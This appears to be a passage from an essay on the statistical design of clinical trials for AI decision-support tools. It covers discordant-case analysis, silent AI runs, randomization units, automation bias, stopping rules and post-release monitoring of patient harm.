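Looking at discordant cases also makes the benefit easier to detect. A trial would need about 3,900 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall fall from 9.8% to 8.0%. It would need about 850 in each arm, about 130 of them discordant, to have the same chance of detecting the fall from 20% to 8% among discordant cases.

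Clinicians reject some of the AI's advice, which narrows the range further. In an AI arm of 1,000 patients, the 1.2% is 12 people. If clinicians kept to their own plan for 4 of the 12, the AI could have harmed at most 8. A panel could examine those 8 cases and judge whether the original plan would have worked, though the Kano study suggests that at least some of the panel should meet the patients.

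These counts vary by chance. With 12 patients out of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the worst-case harm rate runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%, so a trial of this size could not quite show that the AI meets a 2% limit.

### Why record the plan and run the AI silently?

Without the silent AI, researchers would know which patients in the AI arm were discordant but could not find their counterparts in the control arm. They might compare the 8% failure rate among discordant patients in the AI arm with the 9.8% rate among all control patients, and conclude that the advice prevents failure in about 2% of discordant cases. This comparison would understate the true figure of 12%, because discordant patients are harder to treat.

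*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes a method that researchers could use to estimate the average effect without the recorded plan. Clinicians' decisions match the AI's recommendation for 85% of patients in the control arm and 100% in the AI arm. Dividing the overall gain of 1.8 percentage points by that 15-point difference gives an average gain of 12 points among patients whose treatment changed. But this assumes that seeing the AI's recommendation never leads a clinician to reject a treatment they would otherwise have chosen, and it does not identify the patients whose treatment changed.

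The natural comparator is clinicians working without the AI but with their other usual tools. Asking them to write down a plan may change their decisions slightly by making them think harder. A trial could measure this effect by including a small third arm with neither written plans nor AI advice.

Committing to a plan may also change how people respond to advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people agreed with correct advice more often when they saw it alongside the faces than when they had to decide first. But many of those who decided first had already reached the AI's answer before seeing it. After the researchers accounted for this, agreement was higher in the group that decided first. Although face matching differs from medicine, a hospital that plans to show advice immediately should not assume that a trial in which clinicians write their plans first will predict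 how its own clinicians respond.

Clinicians in the control arm also need a chance to revise their plans, since some will change their minds without any advice. If they do so for 2% of patients, the written plan does not always match what they would have done unaided. The 1.2% figure would then exclude any harm the AI did by agreeing with a bad plan that the clinician would otherwise have changed, although the revision rate in the control arm indicates how common such harm could be.

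The trial's protocol has to define what counts as a different action. A change of drug clearly does, but a slightly different dose or an additional leaflet may not. The definition is hardest to write for language models, which often recommend a dozen things at once. If almost every patient is discordant in some detail, looking only at discordant cases hardly narrows the range. In both arms, the AI should also work from the record as it stood when the clinician wrote the plan, because later notes could alter its recommendation.

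Running the AI silently raises an ethical problem when it detects an emergency that the clinician has missed. Investigators can agree in advance on a short list of alerts that someone will always pass on to the clinician. They would then have to report those cases separately, because those control patients did not receive usual care.

### The advice must work through the action

The 1.2% figure depends on the assumption that advice affects a patient's outcome only by changing what the clinician does. Otherwise the AI could also harm patients whose treatment it didn't change. For example, a clinician might tell a patient that the computer agrees, which could make the patient more likely to take the medicine. Reading the advice might also take time away from the examination.

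Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) protect this assumption in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by blinding the people the decisions affect. In their trial of the Wisconsin bail algorithm, arrestees did not know whether the judge had seen its recommendation. A medical trial can blind patients in the same way, and it can define the action broadly enough to include tests, follow-up visits and counselling.

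The patients for whom the AI agreed with the plan provide the same check as the PREPARE patients whose genes gave no reason for a change. In the example, treatment fails in 8% of them in both arms, as it should if the assumption holds. But equal rates do not prove the assumption, because the AI could harm some of these patients and help just as many others. In that case, the whole-trial limit of 8% would apply again.

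### Randomizing patients or clinicians

The bail trial randomized cases, so the same judge saw the recommendation for some arrestees and not for others. This is efficient because it compares each judge's decisions with and without the recommendation. But clinicians who often see an AI's advice may come to rely on it more, start to ignore it, or learn from it and treat their other patients differently.

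Wang and Baiocchi calculate how much a trial can misestimate an AI's benefit when using the AI changes how often clinicians agree with it. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and constant use gradually makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it. A trial that shows them its advice for a random half of their patients produces only about half of that change. Each additional percentage point of agreement adds 0.8 points to the share of correct decisions (0.9 minus 0.1), so the trial understates the long-run gain by about 4 percentage points. If clinicians instead grew tired of the AI's mistakes and began to ignore it, the trial would overstate the gain.

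Randomizing clinicians avoids this problem. Agweyu and colleagues did so at Penda because they thought clinicians could not realistically switch between working with and without the AI from one patient to the next. Even so, a settings error briefly gave some clinicians in the control arm access to the AI. Randomizing clinicians also requires more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician sees 91 patients, as at Penda, and 1% of the variation in outcomes is between clinicians, a trial needs about 1.9 times as many patients as one that randomizes patients individually.

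If an AI recommends something scarce, such as an intensive-care bed, a patient who gets the bed may displace a patient in the control arm. Investigators then need to randomize whole hospitals, and the count of harmed patients has to include those who lost a bed.

When clinicians are the unit, using the AI can also change the plans they write. A clinician who expects the AI to catch mistakes may write a careless plan and then follow the advice, so the AI would seem to be correcting errors it caused. Investigators should therefore compare the share of discordant cases in the two arms throughout the trial. If it stays at 15% in the control arm but climbs to 20% in the AI arm, the discordant patients in the two arms are no longer comparable. The overall comparison, 9.8% against 8.0%, would still be valid.

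Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that measures such changes. Some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose access at staggered times. Comparing new users with clinicians who have never used the AI gives its immediate effect, and comparing experienced users with new ones gives the effect of getting used to it. Comparing clinicians who have just lost the AI with those who never had it shows whether their own skills have declined. The design estimates the overall effect less precisely, so it suits large trials. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, about half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 had examined how the effect changes with repeated use.

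### What the plan reveals about the patient

A clinician's plan can also reflect information that the AI lacks. In *Optimal Regimes for Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022) suggest asking doctors, just before a decision about intensive care, whether they would admit the patient. The trial would then randomly assign the patient to admission, no admission, or whichever the doctor prefers.

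Suppose such a trial finds these survival rates among patients who look identical in the records:

| Doctor's plan | Survive if admitted | Survive if not admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit (half of patients) | 78% | 62% |
| Do not admit (half of patients) | 82% | 90% |
| All patients | 80% | 76% |

An AI that learned from the bottom row would recommend admitting everyone, and 80% would survive. But if doctors followed their own plans, 84% would survive. The AI is wrong about exactly the patients whom doctors would not admit, perhaps because doctors can see that these patients are recovering. An ordinary trial of admission would not reveal the mistake, however large, because it would not record the doctors' plans.

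Stensrud and colleagues use this information to tell doctors when to follow the algorithm, when to follow their own plan, and when to do the opposite of that plan. Doing the opposite can help because doctors sometimes misread a warning sign. They give the example of women in the 19th century who expected a difficult birth and were sent to elite teaching hospitals, where doctors who came from autopsies with unwashed hands gave them fatal infections.

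If the survival rates are known exactly and the doctor follows the instruction, the average outcome cannot be worse than under the doctor alone or the algorithm alone. In practice the rates are uncertain. Stensrud and colleagues tried their method on data from 13,011 patients referred for intensive care in British hospitals, where nobody had randomized admission. They estimated that seven-day survival would rise from 86% to 97% under a rule that used the doctor's plan, but the confidence interval ran from 77% to 100%, so the rule might lower survival. A trial that randomized admission and recorded the doctors' plans would need much weaker assumptions.

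The guarantee also no longer holds if doctors can override the instruction. Stensrud and colleagues say that to study that situation, researchers need to know what doctors intend both before and after they see the algorithm's output. The discordant-case design records both. When Scauda and colleagues rank changes from current care, they assume that current care depends only on patients' recorded characteristics and chance. Their ranking could be wrong if clinicians' choices reflect something else about the patient.

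Plans are less informative if clinicians stop taking them seriously. Laurendeau and colleagues point out that people have little reason to think about a plan they cannot carry out, and that their answers may become unreliable after an algorithm has repeatedly overruled them. For treatments with several stages, they therefore let the clinician decide at first and switch to the algorithm only when switching is expected to improve the outcome. Unreliable answers are less of a problem with an AI that only advises, because the clinician can still carry out the plan.

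### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Wang and Baiocchi sort decisions into four classes, which also show where an AI can do harm compared with current care:

| Clinician's plan | Decision after seeing the advice | Their term | Can the advice have harmed the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | Unchanged | Always aligned | No |
| Different from the AI's | Unchanged | Never aligned | No |
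| Different from the AI's | Adopts the AI's choice | Yielding | Yes |
| Same as the AI's | Moves away from the AI's choice | Contrarian | Yes |

When a clinician rejects good advice from an AI, the patient misses a benefit but suffers no counterfactual harm, because they get the same treatment they would have had without the AI.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted its answer and 32% of those where they rejected it. Professors accepted it less often than junior doctors did. Overall, after seeing the AI's answers, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong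 ones.

Of those 46 new errors, 33 occurred when the AI had agreed with the clinician's first answer. Counting only the cases where the AI disagreed would have found new errors in 1.0% of assessments instead of 3.5%. Some of the clinicians may simply have changed their minds on a second look, which a control group without advice would have shown. To avoid undercounting new errors, a trial should count every patient whose final treatment differs from the plan, whether or not the AI disagreed with the plan.

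Several experiments have measured what happens when an AI's advice is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. Those whose version gave deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower than those whose version gave error-free advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found the same pattern in nine of ten studies.

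Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. The study first gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then gave wrong ones for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so these figures do not predict the error rate with a real product.

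Doctors do not always defer to an AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but it contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors' notes looked much the same with and without the chatbot, so there was no sign of doctors copying its assessments.

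The bail trial also found that the judge deferred little to the algorithm. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's in 30% of cases without the recommendation and 25% with it. The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the recommendation, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues measured accuracy even though nobody can see whether a detained person would have committed a crime if released. The same method can detect unnecessary treatment. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 patients in each arm would recover without a drug. Researchers can't observe this total, but they can count the patients who recover untreated, who number 560 when clinicians decide without the AI and 600 when they use it. The AI therefore prevents 40 unnecessary prescriptions, and this difference would be the same if the total were 750. The method doesn't show whether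 the drug would have helped the untreated patients who didn't recover.

Researchers can give the trial's clinicians some simulated cases with errors in them, to find out how often the clinicians would catch mistakes that rarely appear in the trial itself. The cases have to be simulated because it would be unethical to give real patients deliberately bad advice.

### Outcomes, subgroups and stopping rules

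The main outcome should matter to patients and occur soon enough for the trial to record it. The people who assess it should not know which arm each patient was in. Follow-up should be long enough for every condition the AI advises on. The 14-day follow-up at Penda was too short for some of them.

Before the trial begins, investigators should also list the adverse events that the advice might cause, such as major bleeding after a recommendation to start an anticoagulant. They can then look for these events in every patient, rather than waiting for someone to report an event as linked to the AI. At Penda, the comparison of deaths and hospital admissions was unplanned. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they set no safety framework in advance, and warn against reading the similar rates as proof that care with the AI is equally safe. A better protocol would state how large an increase in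 serious events the trial has to rule out.

The most useful subgroups reflect the ways the AI could fail. Investigators can divide cases by the direction of the disagreement, since wrongly withholding treatment does different harm from wrongly adding it. They can also examine groups of patients whom the AI's data may describe poorly, as happened with Black patients and COAG's genetic test. Each subgroup contains only a fraction of the discordant cases, so investigators should choose a few in advance and enroll enough patients in each.

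A trial needs stopping rules because its safety board will look at the data several times. If the board tests for a difference at the usual 5% level five times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It makes sense to require strong evidence before stopping for benefit, as the history of Xigris suggests, and less before pausing for harm. For example, the board might pause a trial with equal arms if at least nine of the first ten deaths among discordant patients were in the AI arm, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. A software fault should pause the trial at once, as it did with Control-IQ.

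### What a trial with no serious harms leaves open

If an AI seriously harms a share r of patients, the chance of seeing no such harm in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. A study of 300 patients with no serious harms is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of patients:

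| Patients with no serious harm seen | Highest plausible rate | Possible harms per million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The number of patients whose treatment changed may be much smaller than the number enrolled. If the AI changes treatment for 15% of the 300 patients, only 45 have been exposed to its decisions. Even if none of them is harmed, the true rate of harm among patients whose treatment the AI changes could be more than 6%. To bring that figure down to 1%, the trial would need to enroll about 2,000 patients.

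This arithmetic also assumes that investigators recognize every harm, which they usually can't do if the same event is common without the AI. If 1% of patients go into hospital under usual care, a trial would need about 7,700 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%.

### Monitoring after release

Wang and Baiocchi assume in their design that the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial, so a developer should either keep the same version until the trial ends or analyse each version separately.

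After release, the developer can test an update by running it silently alongside the old version. Suppose the two give different advice for 3% of patients. If advice affects patients only through the action taken, switching to the new version can harm at most 3% of patients compared with the old one. Clinicians can review those cases before the switch, and if the differences involve dangerous decisions, a new trial can concentrate on them. A small overall change could still be serious if most of the 3% were patients with chest pain.

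A different mix of patients can change the harm rate even if the software stays the same. If 30% of cases at a new hospital are discordant, instead of 15% as in the trial, and the failure rate among them remains 8%, the worst-case harm rate doubles to 2.4%. The failure rate may also differ. Hospitals can track how often the AI disagrees with clinicians, how often clinicians defer to it, and what happens to patients whose treatment changes. The first two figures are available immediately, so a sudden change in either can prompt an investigation before anyone knows the outcomes.

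This requires clinicians to keep recording plans after the trial, at least for a random sample of patients. To get a current figure for care without the AI, the hospital could also keep withholding the advice from a small random group. If 5,000 of 100,000 patients were treated without it, the hospital could measure the difference in failure rates to within about 0.8 percentage points, which would be enough to notice if the 1.8-point benefit in the example had disappeared.

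Withholding advice that a trial has found beneficial is hard to justify indefinitely. A hospital could instead withhold it for a limited time after each major update, or introduce the update at different clinics on randomly chosen dates. If clinicians lose skills through long use of the AI, patients treated without it might do worse than patients did before it arrived, and the AI would seem more beneficial than it was.
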